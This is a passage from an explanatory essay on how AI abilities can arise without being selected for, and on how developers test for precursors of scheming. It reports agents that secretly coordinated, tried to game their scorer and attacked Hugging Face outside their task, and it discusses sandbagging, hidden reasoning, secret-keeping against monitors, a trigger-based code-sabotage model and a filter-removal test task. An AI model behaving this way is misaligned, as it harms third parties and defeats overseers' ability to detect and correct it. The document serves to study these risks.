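However, their definition does not require redesign, so it could include some uses that Grzankowski and colleagues exclude. If people keep buying WD-40 because it lubricates, that use helps keep the product on the market. Similarly, customers may keep using a model because of an ability that its developers never planned, and the developers may preserve that ability in the next version. The ability would then be an exaptation of the product line. Criminal uses are unlikely to qualify, because they give developers a reason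 to restrict the model.

Further training fits the biological idea much better. When fine-tuning or RL rewards a new use of an existing ability, training preserves and refines that ability. Grzankowski and colleagues use this to argue that a chatbot is more than a text predictor, since its later training rewards useful answers. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the model's command of language is an exaptation for answering questions, and the refinements are secondary adaptations.

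Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, studied this kind of co-option in a system that creates video-game levels and trains a small neural network to play each one. The system periodically tests every network on every level. If a network trained on another level does better than the one currently training on a level, it takes over and continues training there. A network must therefore be useful on a level before it has practised on it, and is refined afterwards. Transfers between distinct kinds of level were rare but crucial to the system's success, and earlier experiments had found levels that networks could not master by training on them from scratch. But the researchers built these transfers into the system, whereas in ordinary training developers decide which model to train further and on what.

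Once training has rewarded a new use of an ability for long enough, the ability is largely an adaptation for that use, whatever its origin. If Anthropic rewarded Claude Mythos Preview for producing working exploits, then its skill at producing them is no longer just a side effect of learning to code.

### The Hugging Face incident

A model can also put its abilities to a new use while pursuing a task. In July 2026, some of the agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

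OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method and had begun to look for ways to cheat.

The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the scorer (the program that graded them) operated. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had set up no such check. METR had another AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged that about 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' work. METR did not have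 time to inspect these classifications closely and says the two motives often overlapped.

ExploitGym tasks require exploits, so the incident did not reveal hacking skill as a by-product. The agents used that skill on a target nobody had assigned, to learn about their own grading. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The incident is therefore more informative about the agents' propensities than about their capabilities.

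By Gould and Vrba's definition, the attack was probably another effect put to use. METR describes the agents as taking a test, and a test does not normally change a model's parameters. Similarly, an animal does not evolve by using an old skill to solve a new problem. The attack could have become an exaptation if OpenAI had then trained the model on these attempts and the attack had raised their scores.

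Something like this may already have happened with the message boards. METR reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May. If the boards helped them score better, RL would have strengthened the habit of using them. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so some of their cooperation may have been taught behaviour that appeared in an unplanned setting. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular RL runs reinforced such behaviour or it emerged unexpectedly.

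### The argument from human intelligence

Natural selection shaped the human brain for ancestral tasks such as finding food and dealing with other people, yet it can also do mathematics and plan a flight to the Moon. Mathematics is at least an effect of that brain, but it is an exaptation only if it helps people survive and have children, which is doubtful for most algebra.

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, used this history in 2022 to support a forecast about AI. His argument has four main premises:

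1. At some point, an AI system will generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It will probably not need explicit training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers.
2. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training draws systems towards general competence.
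3. Nothing draws a system's goals towards the intended ones with similar force. Selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but humans invented contraception.
4. A highly competent system has reasons to get around restraints such as a shutdown procedure, because it cannot achieve its goals if somebody turns it off.

Soares concludes that a system's alignment will fail at the same time as its abilities leap ahead, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In a follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he reviewed research proposals of the time and argued that the field was neglecting this problem.

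The first premise is a strong version of the claim that training can produce abilities nobody selected. The human case supports the possibility well. As evidence that such a change can be sudden, Soares points out that humans with machines rapidly surpassed other animals in speed through the air, altitude and the weight they could carry. He concedes that sceptics may see little further evidence for his view until it is too late. He might change his mind if AI systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp turn, but he does not specify those thresholds.

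In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope accepts that humans made such a leap but disputes what it implies. He begins with animals that learn throughout their lives but lose almost everything they have learned when they die, because only genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans escaped this limit through culture, which passes on part of what each generation has learned.

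Pope estimates the resulting speed-up by supposing that a brain makes two small updates a second for a generation of 20 years, and that one part in 10,000 of what it learns enters the culture. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so for each genetic step culture takes

2 × (6.3 × 10⁸) × 1/10,000 ≈ 126,000

steps, which Pope rounds to 100,000. The calculation treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative, and nobody knows the true share of learning that survives. But if it were only one part in a million, culture would still be over 1,000 times faster.

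Pope argues that AI training has no similar reserve of lost learning, because developers use most of their computing power to train one large model and keep the result. They discard that work when they train the next model from scratch, but the next model uses much more computing power. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + …), so recovering their work would not produce a leap comparable to the human one.

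Pope says that to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create a learning system inside another one, with no human values in its objective. The developer would then give the inner system billions of times more optimisation than the outer one and let it run unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this.

He also rejects the argument from contraception. Each person today learns from scratch from modern experience, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one. Modern and ancestral people are therefore more like two models trained on different data than one model before and after release.

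### What later exchanges added

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* challenges these conditions, arguing that an inner system need not be deliberate, and that it need not receive billions of times more optimisation if it is already better at the relevant tasks. It also objects to ignoring evolution entirely. If humans had gained their abilities slowly and had consciously pursued reproduction, it argues, we would take that as some reassurance about AI, so the opposite history must be some reason for concern.

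The standard rule for updating beliefs shows how much it should count. Let H be the claim that AI will take a sharp left turn, and E the human history that we observe. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

If Pope's explanation of the human leap is correct, we would expect to see that leap whether or not AI will take a similar turn, so the last fraction is close to 1. The *Response* argues persuasively that it is not exactly 1. If the fraction is 1.5, someone who starts with a 10% belief in H should raise it to about 14%. On these figures, evolution is some evidence for H, but a strong belief in H would have to rest mostly on other considerations.

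A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that Pope's account of culture leaves out too much. Progress requires people to generate ideas, pass them on, select the good ones, and keep building on them, but Pope concentrates on passing them on, which language models already do well. The review argues that the publicly available models of its time could not build lasting knowledge from ideas they had judged correct, and that AI could go far beyond human knowledge if it learned to do this. It also notes that mathematicians can make progress for a month without new data, which counts against Pope's view that an AI's range of abilities will widen only as its training data does.

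The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed some of this culture, on a very small scale. One of them, near the end of its budget, passed its notes to a successor with the same task and much more time. Agents that work for days and then stop lose what they have learned, much as Pope's animals do, unless they leave notes, although most of their ability remains in the model's parameters. When some agents spread a false prediction about system resets, others soon refuted it. METR thinks the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone. It found no sign that the group had achieved its aim of deceiving the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period METR examined.

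Pope allows that AI progress could accelerate sharply, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they seek out data that give them new abilities. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave time for experiments. To support this, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and he expects no serious conflict between any pair. The *Response* argues that techniques which work at one level of capability may fail at a much higher one, which is the case in dispute.

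Pope's reply weakens the prediction of a sudden leap more than it weakens the idea of unselected abilities. He argues that the brain's architecture changed very little while culture developed rapidly. If so, people must have had a latent capacity to learn mathematics before there was anyone to teach them. Evolution still did not select for that capacity, though it took thousands of years of accumulated culture to bring it out.

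### Differences between training and evolution

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts every parameter according to its own effect on the loss. Natural selection acts on much less information, because an animal's genes succeed or fail together. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, add that a genome encodes how cells build a body, so a gene influences the brain only indirectly. Training is therefore better than selection at building any skill that reduces the loss even slightly, which makes useful by-products more likely. It is also better at removing side effects that increase the loss. Neither process corrects side effects that don't affect success.

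Genomes are better than networks at reusing whole structures. Erden and Faltings describe an experiment in which a change to the genes that control eye development made fruit flies grow eye-like structures on their wings. Networks have no comparable set of master switches that researchers can read. But a prompt can have a similar result by bringing an existing skill into use without changing any parameters, so a user can co-opt that skill with very little effort.

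Evolution and training also differ in what happens to unused traits. A bacterium uses energy and materials to copy DNA it does not need, and mutations gradually damage genes that selection no longer protects. In a finished model, the parameters stay fixed and each token takes about the same computation whether or not the model has an unused ability, so a dangerous ability can remain for as long as people keep the model. Further training, however, can erase abilities that a genome might preserve. Erden and Faltings point out that a genome can switch off a trait and keep the machinery for it, whereas training a network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. But developers cannot rely on this overwriting to remove dangerous knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated articles brought some of it back.

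Our ancestors had no rocketry textbooks, but a language model's training data describe programming, chemistry, fraud and many other human skills. Dangerous abilities can therefore appear much sooner than the human example would suggest. They are also easier to anticipate, because developers can inspect the data. Inspection helps less with skills that a model discovers by trial and error in reinforcement learning.

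Developers can repeat a training run with one element removed, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of humans. Developers can also save copies of a model throughout training and examine its activations. Pope cites OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Of the differences between training and evolution, these opportunities to study the process are the most favourable to safety, but only if developers use them.

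Another difference from evolution is that all copies of a model have the same latent abilities. Only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved citrate use, and the other eleven did not gain the ability from it. But once one user finds a prompt that brings out a dangerous skill in a model, anyone with access to that model can use the same prompt. A tester who finds the skill first also learns that every copy has it.

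### A possibility, but not a probability or a date

Evolution provides several clear examples of a process that rewards one thing and produces abilities that serve quite another. Even one is enough to refute the claim that a system trained only to predict text or repair programs can't become good at anything else.

Estimating a probability would also require cases in which no such capability appeared. Many animal lineages evolved large brains and only one built spacecraft, but we cannot turn that into a rate for AI, because those animals did not learn from human text or train by gradient descent. Biology's closest equivalent to a rate is Barve and Wagner's count of extra foods, which required a list of foods to test. Nobody has an agreed list of dangerous uses to test models for, or a large sample of independently trained models.

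It is even harder to use evolution to predict when a capability will appear. Generations can't be converted into training steps, and timing varies greatly even within one species, as the rival citrate experiments showed.

The vocabulary is more useful than the forecast because it leads testers to ask what training originally rewarded, what the ability is being used for now, and who or what put it to that use. The last answer affects which defences can work. Restricting access can stop a stranger from prompting a model, and keeping the parameters secret can stop outsiders from fine-tuning it. Neither would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

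## How evaluations look for precursors

Developers want to find out about a dangerous ability before a model has all of it, so they also test for its parts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, reconstructed the usual procedure from the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For a model that already exists, testers list the ways it could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. They cannot test a model that nobody has trained yet, so they look for precursors in the current one:

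1. Identify how a future model could cause harm.
2. Work out which precursors would appear before the dangerous ability.
3. Design proxy tasks, which stand in for those precursors.
4. Try to get the current model to do the proxy tasks.
5. If it ever succeeds, stop development or deployment until there are sufficient precautions.

### The procedure applied to scheming

Scheming, in which a system covertly pursues a goal its developers do not share, is too vague to test for until someone specifies what harm it would do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists six ways a model could do harm from inside an AI company. For example, it could deliberately do poor safety research or tamper with the training data of later models.

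Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify calling such a list complete, because an AI system may notice opportunities that humans miss. They are more hopeful about listing the ways people could misuse AI, since testers only have to think of everything that human attackers could.

One item on Anthropic's list is a model that hides a security weakness in the company's code to help later misaligned models. The candidate precursors are the abilities it would probably need to do this during ordinary programming work: knowing that somebody checks the code, predicting what the checker would notice, writing the weakness, and keeping the plan out of any reasoning that people can read. A model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden weakness, but Barnett and Thiergart say there is no good general method for showing that one ability must come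 before another.

A proxy task for the last steps might give the model an ordinary programming job and a harmless secret one, while a second AI system watches for suspicious behavior. The model's failure is reassuring only if it has no other route to the harm. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can assume this for autonomous systems, which may not approach a task as a human would.

Testers have to draw out the model's full ability. When testing for misuse, they can give themselves advantages over an attacker, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public can use the model only through a monitored service. When testing for scheming, they have no human attacker to outdo, so they have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart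 see no way, currently, to justify claiming that testers have reached that limit.

Acting on a result also requires a gap between the precursor and the danger. Suppose that the precursor appears when training uses an amount of computing power C_p, that the dangerous ability appears at C_d, and that testers run their tests each time computing power has grown by a factor of k. They can be sure of at least one test in the gap only if

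C_d / C_p ≥ k

If evaluators test models at 1, 4 and 16 units of training compute, a precursor that appears at 1.5 and a dangerous ability that appears at 3 will both first show up in the test at 4. Even this example is optimistic, because better data and algorithms also raise a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can predict the size of the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability, and that there may be no gap if both depend on some third factor.

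They want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They say nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for systems that act autonomously, so their proposal, if applied strictly, would stop work on the most capable systems now. A milder reading is that when a system fails a proxy task, it is less likely to be dangerous, though not proven safe. They accept that tests are informative without the justifications, but they do not think developers should use such tests to argue that a system is safe.

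### A shared list of components

Developers could at least look for the same precursors. Pistillo and Stix propose a "zoning taxonomy", a shared list that breaks each dangerous ability into components and orders them by how close they are to it. They took the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop. Their example for scheming runs roughly as follows, from the most distant abilities to the closest:

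- The model can reason about itself, achieve goals, and reason about the fact that others can affect it.
- It can reason about the oversight it is under, about its goals differing from other people's, and about pursuing them covertly.
- It can work out that discovery would make success less likely, and that it would need to evade or disable oversight.
- It can achieve goals covertly, hide its abilities, and pretend to have the intended goals.
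- It can do all this under strong oversight.
- It can game evaluations without anybody noticing.

Pistillo and Stix offer this ordered list only as an illustration, and would like later versions to show how the abilities depend on one another. The order is less convincing towards the end of the list, because a model could learn to conceal something without reasoning about oversight. For instance, if flawed scoring rewarded answers that left out an awkward detail, training could directly teach the model to leave such details out.

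Testers would need to catch scheming early, because once a model can hide its abilities, its failures on the remaining tests mean much less. But the abilities on the list that are furthest from scheming are too general to give much warning. An assistant that can explain who supervises it already has some of them, and OpenAI's o3 was reasoning about possible alignment tests before it had any safety training.

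Pistillo and Stix also want the taxonomy to determine who is told about a precursor and when. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised to share detailed information with "trusted actors", but the commitments don't specify what to share or when. Companies often disclosed information when they released a model or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card, which reports the safety tests, in August.

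Under the proposal, a developer that found a precursor in its own tests would report it immediately, before releasing the model, to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. That body would protect the information more strictly as models came closer to the dangerous ability, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with foreign counterparts that could keep it equally secure.

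Pistillo and Stix point out that other industries already disclose such figures in advance. An American nuclear plant's licence, for example, includes its maximum power level. The comparison supports early disclosure, but unlike power, a model's closeness to scheming has no agreed unit.

### Replacing the companies' own thresholds

In his 2025 paper, Pistillo goes further and argues that a standard taxonomy should replace the thresholds in companies' safety policies. Those thresholds differ from company to company, and some are vague. OpenAI's policy at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase reasonable observers could interpret differently. If every company tested for the same components, outsiders could more easily check whether a model had reached one and whether the company had responded as promised.

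A company that found a listed precursor would then have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Without a convincing one, it would pause development or deployment. Pistillo concedes that current safety cases give far less assurance than is expected in aviation or nuclear power, and he cites Greenblatt's estimate that leading AI companies have less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance cases. But he argues that even a weaker argument helps to justify a decision and improve the policy if outsiders can follow it.

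Pistillo himself raises serious practical objections to the taxonomy. Researchers understand AI abilities too poorly to list their components accurately, experts may never agree, and any list would need constant updating. An international standard usually takes about three years, so one begun when he wrote would be ready in early 2028. Defining the existing thresholds more precisely might be quicker.

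He answers that experts could start with the parts they agree on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could draw up a first version for standards organisations to refine later. This deals with the delay better than with the uncertainty. Companies could agree that a component is necessary without anyone having shown that it is, and a shared list could lead them all to overlook the same things. Still, outsiders could criticise a partly wrong shared list more easily than a dozen private ones.

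### Early-warning levels in current policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, most of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A policy can give early warning by setting an alarm below the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, or by tracking the capability's components. Among the three developers whose plans Barnett and Thiergart studied, Google DeepMind has the most explicit alarms. None of the three has adopted a taxonomy like Pistillo and Stix's.

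Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to each level. The company also sets an "alert threshold" to flag models that may reach a critical level before their next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer examination and a response plan.

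That plan may be to raise the alert threshold, if the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company raise a threshold that a model has just reached. The first version of the framework was similarly flexible. In it, Google DeepMind said it would pause or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, if a model reached an evaluation threshold before safeguards were ready.

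The April update also added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. It included one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for misalignment, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation. The weapons level covers a lesser degree of the same danger, whereas the misalignment level covers stealth and situational awareness, which are much closer to components of scheming.

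Anthropic used to keep a margin below its thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to release a model with its standard safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that required stronger ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy, rewritten in February 2026, now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

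Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect since July, sets four thresholds. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, so it has evidently not done so yet. The threshold for misaligned AI works a little like an early warning, because it applies once sabotage is merely plausible. A model reaches it when it is heavily used, has access to sensitive systems, and has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could therefore move an existing model past this threshold by giving it more access, without changing its abilities.

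OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The original version also had Low and Medium levels, which *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues were useful for judging how far a model was from danger. Reaching High can still warn that a model is approaching Critical, but a model at High may already help people cause severe harm. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

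The framework covers scheming less fully. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards among the areas where the company is still developing threat models and tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version because only its cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that became better at deceiving its overseers but not at attacking computers would not trigger them.

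### Whether Mythos Preview could act unnoticed

By April 2026, Anthropic could no longer assume that Mythos Preview lacked the skills for sabotage. Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to carry out every task in the company's six scenarios if it had enough computing time, was not monitored, and could retry after failing. The company therefore tested for the abilities the model would need to complete those tasks covertly and on the first attempt.

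One requirement is opaque reasoning, which means working through a problem without writing the relevant thoughts in visible text. Researchers have often found important omissions in models' written reasoning, so Anthropic does not claim that it is a complete account. Anthropic claims only that a model that leaves a subject out of the text loses the benefit of writing about it step by step, so its reasoning on that subject is probably fairly simple.

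Two results support this. Mythos Preview could handle much longer mathematical tasks with written reasoning than without it. It also did as well when Anthropic paraphrased its reasoning, so it was apparently not hiding useful information in the exact wording. But Anthropic believes the model benefits slightly from meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, which means some useful computation leaves no readable trace. The evidence also comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and subtle sandbagging may not need much step-by-step reasoning.

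The model would also have to keep a secret. In SHADE-Arena, which resembles the proxy task described above, models must complete a secret side task undetected. In runs with long written reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. On a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own work, Mythos Preview did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, an AI investigator tried to extract a password during long conversations, and no recent model reliably kept it secret.

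Finally, a covert saboteur would need to choose when to act. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of success, the most effective prompt led it to attempt just one SHADE-Arena task, on which it succeeded about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate on the private test, so the improvement on SHADE-Arena may have been a coincidence. The model was also worse than its predecessors at performing a harmless action at a chosen low rate, a skill that could help a saboteur avoid detection by acting very rarely.

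Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's covert abilities were somewhat stronger than those of earlier models but still weak. This gave the company "moderate confidence" that its monitoring would detect the actions that most of the scenarios require.

### The limits Anthropic reports

Anthropic acknowledges three main limits of these tests. None of them reproduces the sabotage Anthropic is worried about. Several put the secret in the prompt, and a secret placed there may be harder for a model to avoid mentioning than a goal it acquired in training, so the tests could underestimate how well a scheming model would keep its own secret. Anthropic also mostly did not fine-tune the model to bring out its best performance.

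On SHADE-Arena, neither better prompts nor a version of the model trained to refuse less significantly raised the success rate. Refusals are therefore an unlikely explanation for the low scores, but the model could still be sandbagging for some other reason, especially as it can probably tell that these are tests.

Fine-tuning is the obvious next step, but rewarding a model for evading a monitor that reads its reasoning could teach it the skill the test is meant to measure. Anthropic suggests training a model to have a hidden goal and then observing it in realistic work, which would also keep the goal out of the prompt.

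Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely, partly because scores on the side tasks changed plausibly from one model to the next. To sandbag, Mythos Preview would have had to aim for a score slightly above its predecessor's without revealing the plan in its reasoning. However, Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview on the password and low-rate tests, which Anthropic found surprising. In one transcript from a separate test, Mythos Preview also chose a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

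A mistake in training may also have affected these abilities. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the program that calculated the reward had access to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had meant to avoid this, since rewarding reasoning that looks good can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much the mistake mattered. If it strengthened the model's ability to keep secrets, that ability is partly a by-product of the mistake.

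A model might also escape detection without being good at secrecy. To check its audits, Anthropic trained a model to add faults to code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic did not train the model to conceal this behaviour, but the audit still missed it because the conditions that triggered it never arose. A low score on secret keeping is therefore less reassuring when a behaviour appears only in rare circumstances.

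### Google DeepMind's level for stealth

Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment combines stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) with situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running). A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

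Anthropic's tests of secret keeping and opaque reasoning mainly concern stealth. Situational awareness matters more for choosing when to act. Anthropic had no test designed for that skill and measured it with a variant of its side tasks. Anthropic treats weakness in these abilities as one of several reasons to trust its monitoring, while at Google DeepMind, reaching the level starts periodic risk assessments that also cover high-risk use inside the company.

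If Google DeepMind judges the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, which would become less reliable as models got better at opaque reasoning. Version 2.0 of the framework had a separate level for the point at which automated monitoring would no longer be adequate. The current version has only one level for stealth, and its higher levels for misalignment measure how far AI speeds up or automates AI research. It sets no alert threshold for the point at which monitoring stops working, so the company would have to notice this in its periodic assessments.

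## Whether precursor tests give warning in time

Once tests exist for both a precursor and the dangerous ability it is expected to precede, testers can back-test the precursor, checking in hindsight whether it would have given a warning. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports a back-test of the organisation's own tests for scheming.

### Apollo Research's back-test

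In May 2024 Apollo Research built tests for self-reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to keep track of what somebody else knows), both of which it considered necessary components of scheming. Self-reasoning is also among the most basic abilities on Pistillo and Stix's list. Apollo never published these tests, but it based its assessment in GPT-4o's system card on them. In December 2024 it released tests of scheming itself. These give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users want something else, and record whether it uses deception or sabotage.

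In one self-reasoning task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a safety filter blocks that word. The model must notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. In one theory-of-mind task, the model orders items for a party at which the user will learn the sex of their baby. The model finds out what to order from a doctor's email, then has to delete two emails and avoid mentioning the baby's sex to the user.

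Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differ in how much help they give. The easy version of the filter task explains the filter and names the file with the forbidden words, while the hard version gives no hint. In one scheming task, the easy version suggests that the model copy itself to another computer, and even the hard version tells it to achieve its goal whatever it takes.

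Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models and compared the average scores with a published measure of general ability. The correlation with general ability was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests. Squaring these figures shows that general ability accounted for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only about a sixth in scheming scores. With 22 models, the scheming correlation just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

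The researchers then tried to use the scores as an alarm. They wanted a rule such as "no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on the scheming tests." A model that broke this rule would be a miss, because it would scheme without setting off the alarm. For each level of difficulty, they tried ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds.

Some pairs of thresholds produced few misses, but often for trivial reasons. For example, Apollo Research mentions a scheming threshold of 0.85. If almost no model scores above that, an alarm has almost no cases to miss. Many pairs failed when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk cases.

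The precursor scores also poorly predicted how high a model would score on scheming. The easy precursor tests predicted scores on the easy scheming tests better than the medium and hard precursor tests predicted scores on theirs, but nobody could have known in 2024 which of the later tests would be easiest to predict.

The hard versions of the precursor tests were uninformative or misleading. A precursor should be easier than the ability it comes before, so models should score higher on it. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. The researchers attribute this to the design of the hard tasks, which often depend on one unexpected insight. In the filter task, for example, a model must realize that software is altering its output. Because this rarely happens elsewhere, even a very capable model may never check for it and will then score zero. A zero on this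 task therefore doesn't show that a model cannot reason about itself.

Scheming may therefore still require self-reasoning despite the poor predictions, because a test can fail to measure a necessary component. The scheming tests also had a weakness, which was that they measured a mixture of capability and propensity. A model that could scheme but was disinclined to would get a low score, and a correct warning from the precursor tests would look like a false alarm.

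Apollo calls its analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests. The back-test also compared models' scores, not the dates on which successive models crossed each threshold, so it measured whether precursors predict scheming but not how many months of warning they give.

Apollo Research recommends more research into predicting test results, and advises testers to measure the dangerous ability directly wherever possible before resorting to precursors. With a direct test, testers don't have to guess which components matter, but if the model shows the full ability, the warning has come too late. Adding hints to the test might give some earlier warning. A model that can complete a dangerous task only with detailed help is probably closer to doing it alone than one that fails even with that help, though testers would have to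 back-test this assumption as well.

### How a warning can fail

Apollo's result concerns tests that measured the wrong thing. A good test can also fail to give warning if the dangerous ability appears before the precursor, or too soon after it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could happen.

Testing more often would help if the gap between the two abilities is only shorter than the time between tests, as in the earlier example with computing power, but not if both abilities arrive together. Better elicitation can make them arrive together without any further training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory faults. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and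 all of them when it had several attempts. A tester using the original set-up would have thought the model was far from this ability. An ability that depends on several components can also rise steeply when they improve together, as in the earlier example of a task with ten steps.

A model may also gain the dangerous ability in a way that does not require the precursor, just as the thief in the earlier example could use explosives. A test for the precursor would then give no warning, however often testers ran it.

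How much a missed warning matters depends on who would cause the harm. If the danger is misuse, the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it, provided nobody steals it first. If the danger is a misaligned model, training it and using it inside the company may already cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can indicate the latest point at which developers must act, but this does not show that waiting until then is safe.

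A record of successful predictions would be the best reply to these objections. But Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* that there may be few generations of models before a dangerous one, which would leave few chances to build such a record.

### Turning a gap into days

To see how often developers would need to test, we can express the gap as a length of time, using a measure METR publishes called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here means how long a human expert takes to do the task, not how long the model works on it.

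METR gives each model a large set of software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR then fitted a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 0.5. This is the same formula as the earlier one for capability, with log₂ h as the level of ability and log₂ t as the difficulty.

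METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, found that the longest time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Suppose that a model able to do 10-hour tasks sets off the alarm and that one able to do 40-hour tasks is dangerous. Both thresholds are invented. If the doubling time is d, the gap between them lasts

G = d · log₂(40/10) = 2d

or 178 days. With a doubling time of four months, it lasts about eight months.

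A company that tests every six months, or about 183 days, could miss the shorter gap altogether. If a model crosses the alarm threshold the day after a test, it crosses the dangerous threshold on day 179, four days before the next test. If the model is equally likely to cross the alarm threshold on any day between tests, the chance of missing the whole gap is only about 3%.

The more serious problem is what remains of the gap after the test. Suppose that the company needs 90 days to prepare its safeguards. With a 178-day gap, a six-monthly test leaves it enough time in only about 48% of cases. With the eight-month gap, this rises to about 84%. To be certain of having A days to prepare, the company must leave no more than T days between tests, where

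T + A ≤ G

For the 178-day gap, that means testing at least every 88 days.

Real progress is less smooth than this, because developers train and release models one at a time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. A single jump that large could take a company past both thresholds between one finished model and the next. Testing saved copies of a model during its training would reduce this risk.

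### Uncertainty about the doubling time

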